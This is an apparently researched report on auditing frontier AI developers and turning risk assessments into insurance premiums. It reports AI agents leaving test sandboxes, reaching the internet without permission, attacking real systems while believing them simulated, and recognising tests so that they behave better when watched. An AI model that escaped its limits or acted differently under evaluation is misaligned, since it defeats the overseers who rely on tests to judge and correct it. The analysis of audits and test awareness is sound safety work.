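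An assessment is auditable if a second qualified party with the same access could check the evidence, repeat the tests and reach the same rating. Whether it is auditable does not depend on how favourable its findings are to the developer. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a similar standard, under which auditors would record their procedures, evidence, criteria and reasoning in enough detail for another auditor to verify the results. Their proposal is the most detailed so far, but some of them work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC, which assess AI systems or rely on such assessments. That is a reason to give less weight to their argument for more audits, but not to their account of what an audit can miss.

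### Practices, capabilities and losses

People use "risk assessment" to mean three things. An audit of practices checks whether a company does what it promises, such as testing each model before release. An evaluation of capabilities measures what a model can do, and sometimes what it tends to do. An estimate of loss gives the probability of a harm and its cost.

In the blackout example, an auditor might confirm that the developer followed its release procedure, and an evaluator might find that the model broke into a simulated grid in 12 of 20 attempts. Neither finding gives the yearly chance of an attack on a real grid, or the $12 billion it would cost. Estimating those requires assumptions about how many agents would try and how well grids are defended.

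A developer can also do well on one kind of assessment and badly on another. Before the Hugging Face breach, a capability evaluation could have accurately described the hacking skill of OpenAI's models. Only an audit of practices could have found that on-call staff let a test continue after a monitoring alert.

A second auditor would check each kind of assessment differently. They could rerun capability tests on the same model. To check practices, they would reread the documents and interview staff. For a loss estimate, they could check only the data, assumptions and arithmetic, because a catastrophe can't be repeated.

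### How much the auditor can see

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. The costs are their own loose estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor sees | What the audit can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, some internal documents, a few key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
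| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Parts of the models' internals, samples of training logs, past incidents, staff from several departments | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, and any process or decision the auditor asks about | Collusion, tampered monitoring or hardware |
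| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything above, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026 only AAL-1 was in use. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for leading developers.

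The Hugging Face breach shows how much the audit level matters. An AAL-1 audit of GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have missed the research model that led the break-in, because OpenAI never meant to release that model. Brundage and colleagues call this error portfolio blindness, where an accurate assessment of one product gives a wrong picture of the company. An AAL-2 auditor would see records of past incidents and might have learned that agents had reached the internet without permission in late May. An AAL-3 auditor could have followed up on any leads from that incident.

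An audit costing $1 million is 0.2% of a $500 million bond but 2% of a $50 million policy, a large expense before the insurer has covered any losses. Policyholders such as hospitals also can't give auditors access to the developer, so it makes more sense for insurers to share one deep audit of each foundation model and check separately how each policyholder uses it.

### Methods that a second auditor could follow

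A second auditor can make little use of access without knowing what the first one did, so the first auditor's report has to state the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools the model had, the scoring rules and the result that would have changed the rating. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to register these before they see any results, so that nobody can choose a convenient pass mark afterwards.

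A pass mark alone isn't enough, because repeated tests give slightly different answers. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for testing software. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them. If p is the true rate and n the number of independent scenarios, the typical error of such a measurement is

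√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a rate of 3.1% and 1,800 scenarios, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points. If the rating scheme called a model "low risk" below 3%, a second auditor who drew 1,800 new scenarios of the same kind would have about a 40% chance of measuring less than 3% and giving the same model a better rating. Halving the error would take four times as many scenarios. It would be easier to state in advance how the scheme treats results close to the threshold.

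Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that is met when AI has doubled the speed of the company's research progress. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached it. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects that the estimate was 1.88 times, with a 95% range of 1.62 to 2.28. The policy did not specify how to treat this uncertainty, so two honest auditors with the same data could have disagreed, one using the best estimate, which is below the threshold, and the other the top of the range, which is above it. The day after release, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

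Audits that use AI to read the evidence are even harder to repeat. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach later wrote that the analyses they got from AI agents were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". To repeat that analysis, a second auditor would need the same agents and instructions. They should also read a random sample of transcripts without using AI.

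### Four standards an auditor could apply

Auditors also need criteria to judge a company against. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets out how organisations should manage AI through policies, assigned responsibilities and regular reviews. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary guidance, and nobody issues certificates for it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, launched STAR for AI in October 2025. Companies in the programme publish answers about their security controls, and a higher level also requires an ISO 42001 certificate. AIUC-1 is AIUC's own standard for AI agents.

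| Standard | Does it set performance benchmarks? | How often does it change? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | ISO reviews its standards at least every five years |
| NIST framework | No, companies choose their own measures | Published in January 2023, with a formal review planned by 2028 |
| STAR for AI | No | No fixed timetable |
| AIUC-1 | It requires outside testing at least every quarter, but sets no common pass mark | Every quarter |

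A company could therefore hold an ISO 42001 certificate while its agent regularly broke out of its sandbox, as long as the company had a sound process for managing the problem. Auditing a company's practices is legitimate, but an insurer can't treat the result as a measure of how the agent behaves.

The AIUC-1 standard comes closest to what an insurer needs. Its frequent revision suits AI, since Trout and colleagues cite research showing that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. But the revisions make ratings harder to compare, so each certificate has to identify the edition used. AIUC has a motive to keep the standard easy enough to meet that it attracts customers, but as an insurance business it also loses money if certified agents cause expensive claims.

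Standards without benchmarks can still matter in court. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that the NIST framework may carry legal weight although it is voluntary, because American courts consider what was reasonable and not just what was common. They cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat owner negligent for not having a working radio, even though most tugs had none. They want the next version of the framework to require records of how a company weighed each risk and why. A second auditor of the company's practices could then check those records.

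### Which model the rating describes

A rating is valid only for the version of the model the auditor tested. According to thezvi, METR's pre-release test of Mythos 5.2 used an early version that was stronger at AI research than the model Anthropic released. The test therefore errs toward overstating the released model's ability at AI research, but this difference doesn't show whether the early version was more or less likely to misbehave than the released one.

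Even the exact model file doesn't fully identify a product. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards. When Fable 5.2's filters block a request about hacking, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. A test of Fable 5.2 may therefore be partly a test of two other models. Its filters also block about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's did. Anthropic considers the new filters equally robust, but an insurer would want someone to test that.

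A usable rating would identify the model file, the filters, any fallback models, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the tools the agent could use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 does part of this by stating which model each test used and that it was the final version unless otherwise noted. It also says that Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself.

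Ratings go out of date quickly. In the sandbox test, Mythos 5 went outside its limits in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Anthropic released the last two about ten weeks apart, so an investor who applied the September result for Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2 in November would have overstated the rate almost sevenfold. The next version could just as easily have a higher rate, which an old rating would understate.

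Brundage and colleagues propose that a certificate list the conditions it depends on and lapse when one of them changes. Governance might need a full review only once or twice a year, but a new model or serious incident would prompt one immediately. Software would monitor changes in filters and settings. New information can also change a rating even if the model stays the same. Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its September card, citing the recent incidents in its cybersecurity tests. Accountants have rough rules for materiality, or how large an error must be to matter, but AI auditors have not agreed on how large a change in a model should cancel its certificate.

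### METR at Anthropic and four assessors at OpenAI

Until late 2026, outside evaluators usually tested a model for a few weeks under terms negotiated with its developer. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, desks and access to internal tools comparable to the access its own risk teams have. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to a colleague who works on alignment.

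METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and practices without approval. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic may remove only material in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and some details of how the models are built. If METR thinks a cut is excessive, it can object publicly without revealing what was cut. Anthropic withholds the technical details because the evaluators may also work for rival companies, but it will consider sharing them when enough is at stake.

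Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms than METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators, with only METR in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR but can publish without Anthropic's permission. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, need Anthropic's consent to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Their tasks are narrower:

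| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI approves which staff it can speak to freely |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training by trial and error | One training run; OpenAI and METR have not settled the scope of a second assessment |
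| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are its main audience |

OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask Apollo to delay publication. Apollo's terms, quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, bar OpenAI from redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable, and let Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way, but it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

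Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised assessors "employee-like access" in September, but critics say their current access falls well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

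The critics are right about the promise, but thezvi points out a gap that is more serious for an insurer. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. They cover what the models do and how well OpenAI tests them. The failures before the Hugging Face breach were largely failures of practice, such as resuming a test after incomplete repairs, and an assessment of one training run might not reveal them.

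Even a good report is less useful if the auditor has no right to publish its findings. If a developer can suppress reports, an insurer that reads one favourable assessment can't tell whether it was the only one or the best of four. Redactions are easier to tolerate if the auditor says whether they affect its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. In a separate review of an Anthropic risk report, METR tries to mark where it relied on evidence that readers can't see.

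METR's arrangement at Anthropic is the strongest of the five and probably falls between AAL-2 and AAL-3. It is still not fully auditable, because no second party has the same access. If METR rated Anthropic's risk as low, a bond investor would have to trust METR about anything it couldn't publish. The investor's best protection would be a clause letting a second firm re-examine a sample of METR's work under the same confidentiality terms.

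### Models that recognise tests

A second auditor can repeat a test exactly and get the same misleading result if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 flagged suspected tests more often than any other recent Claude model, and that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

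The measured rates depend heavily on the method:

| Model | What researchers measured | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Challenged the tester or refused to go on | About 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Mentioned a test without prompting | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Identified a test when asked afterwards | 45.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mentioned a test, in one alignment evaluation | About 9% |
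| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal signs of suspecting a test | About 29% |

The Sonnet figure comes from Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's results for Opus 4.6, which are the most worrying in the table. Opus 4.6 identified tests far more often than Opus 4.5 when asked (45.5%, up from 12.5%) but mentioned them less often unprompted (2.3%, down from 11.0%). An auditor who only searched transcripts for such remarks would have concluded that the model was recognizing tests less often. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very few such remarks in its own tests, and it treats its count as a minimum because a model can recognize a test without saying so.

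Researchers can also look inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's findings, gives the 29% figure for Mythos Preview. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites a different Anthropic study, which found internal signs of recognition in about 26% of problems from a standard coding test, 16% of a test of destructive coding, and under 1% of real conversations. The low rate in real conversations suggests that the method was detecting something about tests and not just general suspicion.

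Recognition matters only if it changes behaviour. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as

ED = P_T − P_D

where P_T is how often a behaviour occurs under test-like conditions and P_D how often it occurs under conditions like real use. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and a developer claims that the real rate is below 10%. If ED is −20 percentage points, the real rate is 25% and the claim is false.

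They also prove that an average score can't reveal the differential. Suppose half the trials look like tests and half look like real use. One model behaves well in all the test-like trials and none of the others, while another behaves well half the time in both. Both models score 50%, and more trials in the same mixture wouldn't distinguish them, so the auditor has to report the two conditions separately.

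A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Let r be the share of tests that the model recognises, and suppose it never misbehaves in those and behaves normally in the rest. Then

real rate = measured rate / (1 − r)

If the model recognises 29% of tests, a measured rate of 3.1% implies a real rate of about 4.4%, and if it recognises 45.5%, the real rate is about 5.7%. The model would have to recognise 80% of tests for a measured rate of 5% to imply a real rate of 25%, as in the example from Vishwarupe and colleagues. The recognition rates measured so far would therefore be a better reason to raise the price than to ignore the tests. However, this correction would be too small if models mostly recognise the scenarios that would otherwise provoke their worst behaviour, which is plausible because extreme scenarios look the most artificial.

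Experiments suggest that a model's good behaviour in tests depends partly on recognising them as tests. When Anthropic suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of fake or suspicious content, the model misbehaved more in some tests but still did at least as well as its predecessors. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that training cut covert actions by its o3 model from 13% to 0.4%, but warns that better recognition of tests may confound the result.

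A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. In Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, Mythos 5 attacked real systems while writing that it was in a simulation. A model that takes fewer precautions when it thinks nothing is real would look worse in tests than in ordinary use, and would be most dangerous when it mistook ordinary use for a test.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit protocol called TRACE, which runs the same tasks with and without the usual signs of a test and limits the auditor's conclusions to what the comparison supports. The protocol works well for ordinary office or coding tasks, where an auditor can copy real requests, but badly for catastrophes. An agent could reasonably infer that a request to shut down a regional power grid is a test, and no auditor can make the task realistic by using a real grid. Ratings for the worst disasters will therefore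 depend more on examining the model's internals, which outsiders can do only with deep access to the model.

### When the assessed company pays

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client, and researchers have measured how much this can distort results.

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat hired private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system. According to the research funder 3ie, the trial covered 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions, and 233 of them entered the new system. The other plants kept choosing and paying their auditors.

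Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurement and leave a modest profit. For back-checks, technical agencies revisited a random sample of plants, usually within a few weeks, and took the same readings at the same places. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

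Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they could no longer rely on a clean report.

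This is strong evidence that auditors' incentives affect what they report, because plants were randomly assigned to the new system. It is weaker evidence about which remedy worked, since the random assignment of auditors, the central fee and the back-checks all began together. Pollution is also easier to audit than AI, because a back-checker can measure the same chimney with the same instrument, while a second AI auditor may disagree with the first about what a model's behaviour means.

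The small number of frontier developers creates another difficulty. If a back-check always exposes a false report and covers a random share b of reports, an auditor who files k false reports has this chance of being caught at least once:

1 − (1 − b)^k

If b is 20%, an auditor who falsifies 15 reports has a 96% chance of being caught, but one who falsifies two has only a 36% chance. There are perhaps half a dozen frontier developers to audit, so back-checks would have to cover most reports, or at least part of every report, to deter falsification as well as they could in Gujarat.

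Random assignment and fixed fees would be easier to copy. Insurers and bond sponsors could fund a pool that pays the same fee, whatever the result, to an auditor drawn at random from an accredited list. Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 auditors should take no money from the company they examine, and they call for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay for audits. They also want to bar lead auditors from holding shares in the developer and to require a waiting period for people who move between developers and audit firms. Because a long waiting period might leave too few experts, they would let recent employees do narrow technical work under someone else's lead.

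Changing who pays auditors won't remove every kind of dependence. An auditor that depends on a developer for access has some of the same reasons to please it as one that depends on it for fees. METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, but it needed OpenAI's permission to enter the building and an invitation to return. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Random assignment would also help with dependence on access, but only if a law or an insurance contract required the developer to admit whichever auditor was drawn.

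### Signed test results

Cryptography could let outsiders verify a test without seeing the model, through a process called hardware attestation. A computer calculates a hash of the model file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The test then runs inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip that the chip's operator is not supposed to be able to read or change. The chip uses a secret key that its manufacturer built in to sign a statement containing the test result and the hashes of the model and the test. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

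An attested result would help with version control, because a second auditor could confirm that two tests used the same model file. The developer also wouldn't have to hand over its model, and the auditor wouldn't have to reveal questions that the developer might use in training. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried an evaluation with both protections, using software from the nonprofit OpenMined, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

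The signature proves only that a specific test of a specific model file gave a certain result. It doesn't show that the test measured anything relevant or that the model didn't recognise the test. It also doesn't show that customers use the same file with the same filters, unless the developer's live service produces signed statements too. It provides no evidence about practices, such as whether staff respond to alerts.

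Attestation also can't show what the developer left out. If a model has a 10% chance of passing a test on each attempt, a developer that runs it 22 times has a 90% chance of at least one pass, and could publish that result with a valid signature. To prevent this, the enclave would have to number every run and the auditor would have to see the whole sequence. Even then, the developer could run the other attempts on different machines or keep a more dangerous model elsewhere. Ruling that out would require accounting for all of the company's computing power, which Brundage and colleagues expect to be technically difficult. Their AAL-4 design adds unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers who report computing power that is unaccounted for, and the destruction of sample chips to look for tampering.

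The best early use of attestation for an insurer may be back-checks. An auditor chosen at random could rerun a tenth of the original tests in an enclave, on a model file with the same hash, and compare the scores. Secrecy would give the developer little reason to refuse. If the scores differed too much to be due to chance, the insurer would suspend the rating until someone explained the difference.

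## How a risk assessment becomes a premium

After a second auditor confirms a rating, the insurer or bond investor still has to set a price. They estimate how likely a covered disaster is and what it would cost them, then decide how much more to charge in case those estimates are wrong.

### The parts of a premium

The basic formula is

premium = p × L + uncertainty loading + cost of capital + expenses

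where p is the yearly probability of a covered loss and L is the amount the insurer would pay. The uncertainty loading is a margin in case p or L turns out to be too low. The cost of capital is what the insurer's owners expect to earn on the money they put at risk. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of businesses buying AI cover, uses much the same ingredients. It adds up expected loss, a charge for unusually bad losses and expenses, and then applies a multiplier of 2.95, partly to cover capital. That multiplier is a setting in the simulation, not a market price.

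Suppose an insurer agrees to pay the part of a developer's liability between $5 billion and $15 billion, which insurers call a $10 billion layer. Assume also that any disaster that reaches the layer would use all of it. If the yearly probability of such a disaster is 0.01%, the expected loss is $1 million a year. If it is 1%, the expected loss is $100 million. No record of past AI disasters rules out either probability.

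The insurer must also be able to pay claims. Suppose it sets aside $2 billion of capital for this layer and relies on its other funds for the rest. If its owners want a 10% annual return on that $2 billion for putting it at risk, the capital costs $200 million a year. Expenses add $20 million.

| Yearly probability | Expected loss | Capital and expenses | Premium before uncertainty loading |
|---|---|---|---|
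| 0.01% | $1 million | $220 million | $221 million |
| 0.1% | $10 million | $220 million | $230 million |
| 1% | $100 million | $220 million | $320 million |

A hundredfold increase in the estimated risk raises this premium by only 45%. Cutting the risk from 1% to 0.01% would be extraordinary, yet it would save a developer less than a third of its premium. An insurer that trusted the lowest estimate might set aside less capital, but it would still owe $10 billion after a disaster. So for the rarest disasters, a lower premium is a weak reward for safety even when the insurer estimates the risk correctly.

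The uncertainty loading depends on how the insurer combines the estimates. If it thinks 0.01% and 1% are equally likely to be right, it should use their average, 0.505%, which gives an expected loss of $50.5 million. Some forecasters prefer the geometric average, which here is 0.1% and gives an expected loss of $10 million. The choice of average changes the expected loss about fivefold, even though the two estimates stay the same.

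Informed opinion may vary even more. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*, citing Axios, reports that many industry insiders expect a catastrophic AI event within six to 12 months. A security executive called one such scenario, a swarm of agents taking over the internet, "far-fetched". The insiders may have smaller events in mind, but if a disaster that reached the layer had a 50% chance of happening each year, the expected annual loss would be $5 billion.

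Waiting for evidence doesn't help much. If the probability of a disaster is 1% a year, an insurer has a 90% chance of seeing none in ten years. Ruling out a probability that high with the usual 95% confidence would take about 300 years without a disaster, and the risk would have to stay the same throughout.

### Why past claims help so little

Car insurers can price next year's policies from last year's crashes because cars and drivers change slowly. Losses caused by AI have little claims history, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*, and some of it is hard to find. The insurer Allianz Commercial warns in a report that insurers may record AI losses as cyber, crime or product liability claims, according to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026). On current claims data, AI would not rank among Allianz Commercial's 20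 largest causes of commercial losses.

Incident counts are easier to find, but they don't give a rate. The MIT AI Risk Initiative recorded 307 incidents in 2024 and 453 in 2025, a rise of 48%. Business spending on frontier AI more than quadrupled in 2025, according to Trout and colleagues, so recorded incidents per dollar spent fell. But spending is a rough measure of use, and databases miss unreported incidents, so an insurer couldn't safely conclude that AI had become less risky.

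A longer record would also go out of date. If the length of task that agents can complete alone keeps doubling every four months, it will grow eightfold during a one-year policy. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) lists results from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed all ten attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview, from April, succeeded in six out of ten. An insurer that priced a one-year policy in February on a success rate below 5% would have underestimated it by a factor of at least 12 about two months later.

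Cyber insurers also lacked long claims histories at first. Zhu (2026) writes in *Insurance of Agentic AI* that they priced policies from clients' exposure, scenarios and models of large shared losses, and expects AI insurers to do the same. This precedent is encouraging for ordinary losses, because insurers can use each year's claims to correct their prices. Catastrophes are rare, so an insurer might not learn that its price was too low until a disaster bankrupts it.

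### Building the probability from smaller estimates

If an insurer can't estimate p from claims, it can try to construct it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes two methods that nuclear engineers use. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backward through the failures that would have to combine to cause it. An event tree starts from an initial event and works forward, with a probability at each branch.

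In the blackout example from the earlier sections, suppose an agent could enter the grid operator's network by tricking an employee (20% chance) or exploiting a software flaw (10%). If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. If the agent then has a 30% chance of reaching the controls and a 10% chance of defeating the backups, each attempt has a 0.84% chance of causing a blackout. With two attempts a year, the yearly probability of a blackout is about 1.7%.

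Small errors in the probabilities compound. Doubling each of the four raises the chance per attempt to 6.2%, more than seven times the original figure. For AI catastrophes, experts also disagree about which branches belong in the tree.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each one they estimated

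yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers did this first for attackers who barely used AI, and then for attackers whose AI model could solve hacking problems of a given difficulty on two benchmarks. Nine cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates for AI-assisted attackers in one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, which required 50 estimates from each expert. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers also prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five specialists.

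The AI models of late 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The exceptions were espionage by top state agencies and ransomware attacks on large companies, where the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. That result is doubtful because the simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the baseline's, which excluded the worst outcomes and lowered the average.

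In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts estimated, the humans predicted much larger increases in damage, sometimes more than ten times as large. The two groups mostly agreed about probabilities but disagreed about quantities such as the number of attackers, for which the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. If the estimates for attackers, attempts and damage are each 70% too low, multiplying them gives a total that is about 97% too low, because 0.3³ is about 0.03. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions yet.

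Anterola and colleagues used a similar formula to estimate how much extra harm would follow from public access to a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. They started from $500 billion of cybercrime damage a year (90% range: $100 billion to $1 trillion). Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion. On their central assumptions, keeping the extra harm below $1 billion a year would require the developer to reduce effective access to about 1.5% of the public level. That implies about $67 billion of extra harm a year with ordinary public access. They call their inputs illustrative, and when they tried the same method on biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number.

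Even if the $67 billion figure were correct, it wouldn't be enough to price the $10 billion layer. The harm could come from 670,000 attacks that cost $100,000 each, none of which would reach the layer. A catastrophe insurer needs the probability that a single loss is large enough to reach it, which can't be calculated from an average over all attacks.

### Separating the writers from the underwriters

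A causal model covers only the disasters its builders thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a routine for thinking of more. One group writes a detailed story about a disaster. A separate group of underwriters, who decide which risks insurers accept and at what price, estimates how often such a disaster would happen and what it would cost. The organisers add these estimates to those for disasters that have already happened, publish everything and start again with a new story.

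Each kind of disaster adds λ × ξ to the expected yearly loss, where λ is how often it happens and ξ is its average cost. If the writers think of a disaster that would happen once in 1,000 years on average and cost $20 billion, it adds $20 million a year. If analysts who skipped the exercise would notice only 30% of such risks, they would underestimate the expected loss from them by 70%, or an average of $14 million a year for each risk of this size.

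The groups work separately because people who invent a vivid disaster tend to find it plausible. Underwriters who did not write the scenario can decide that it would almost never happen. The routine could therefore lower estimates of some risks as well as identify new risks.

The detail in the stories complicates the probability estimates, though. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist designs a nerve agent with a model's help and leaves it in twenty New York subway cars on a February morning. Knowing that about 5,000 passengers are exposed helps underwriters estimate the cost, but the probability of that exact attack is close to zero because the attacker could choose another day, city or chemical. The insurer needs the combined probability of all similar attacks, and if the writers later produce a second story of the same type, the organisers must avoid counting that probability twice.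 The mathematics also assumes that underwriters' errors about costs average out to zero, which won't be true if they all rely on the same mistaken belief about AI.

The US Treasury already runs part of this process for terrorism. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want the government to copy it for AI. Every year the Treasury publishes a scenario, and all but the smallest relevant insurers must estimate what they would lose. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Estimated losses from an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, exceeded $240 billion. The whole terrorism programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run, and at least 90% of the relevant insurers respond.

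This is good evidence that insurers can estimate the cost of a disaster that has never happened. It is much weaker evidence that they can estimate the probability of one, because the Treasury asks them mainly for losses. In the $10 billion layer, the amount at stake is fixed and all the disagreement is about how often insurers would have to pay it, so an AI version of the Treasury's request would also have to ask for probabilities, which are harder to estimate.

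### Test scores in place of claims

Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers use evaluation scores as "quasi-actuarial data", much as cyber insurers use the results of simulated break-ins. These scores can be available when a model is released, before it has any claims history.

The insurer still has to convert the risk score into an expected loss. Suppose a hospital's AI agent handles 200,000 requests a year and makes a serious error in 0.1% of tests. That suggests 200 serious errors a year. If 1% of them lead to a claim, and the average claim costs $50,000, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. If a new version halves the error rate in tests, the insurer can halve its estimate immediately instead of waiting for two years of claims.

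Most of the uncertainty is in the 1%. An insurer expecting 2 claims a year at each of 1,000 similar hospitals would soon find out whether its conversion was right. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) works through a similar chain, multiplying about 3 million queries a year by three small fractions and a typical loss, and presents it only as an illustration of the method. If all three fractions were three times too low, the expected loss would be 27 times too low. Experience would expose an error that size for frequent claims, but not for a catastrophe.

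A score also leaves out how a business uses the model. Zhu recommends pricing mainly on the authority a business gives an AI system, such as whether it can send payments or only draft them. *CENTRY* (2026) similarly defines AI risk as expected harm, which can change with the deployment even if the model stays the same. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* starts from records of what agents do in real use. Using these records avoids some of the problems with models that recognise tests, but they would contain almost nothing about catastrophes.

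Test results also depend on how much computing power the models are given. In the simulated network attack, a tenfold increase improved their performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Attackers who can afford more computing power than the evaluators used will have a more capable system than the one the insurer priced.

### Paying experts for honest answers

An insurer could ask experts for p, but the people who know most about a model often work for its developer, which would pay more if they gave a high answer. To get around this, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a mandatory government programme that would charge developers a fee for each large training run. A regular survey of experts, including the developers, would set the level of risk used to calculate the fee, and a scoring rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum would determine each expert's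 pay.

The rule, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, asks each expert two things: their own answer, and what share of the others will give each answer. Most of the reward depends on

ln(actual share who gave your answer / share that experts predicted)

where the predicted share is a geometric average. So an answer earns more if it is more common than people expected. The rest of the score depends on the expert's prediction, and falls as that prediction gets further from the actual shares.

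Suppose the survey asks whether a $10 billion disaster has a yearly probability above 0.1%. The experts predict that 25% will say yes, but 40% do. Each "yes" scores ln(0.40 / 0.25), or 0.47, and each "no" scores ln(0.60 / 0.75), or −0.22. Answering honestly gives an expert the highest expected score because people's own opinions affect what they expect of others. An expert who thinks the risk is high has some reason to think others have noticed the same evidence, so she will expect more "yes" answers than the doubters do. As far as she can tell, the answer she believes is therefore the one most likely to be more common than predicted.

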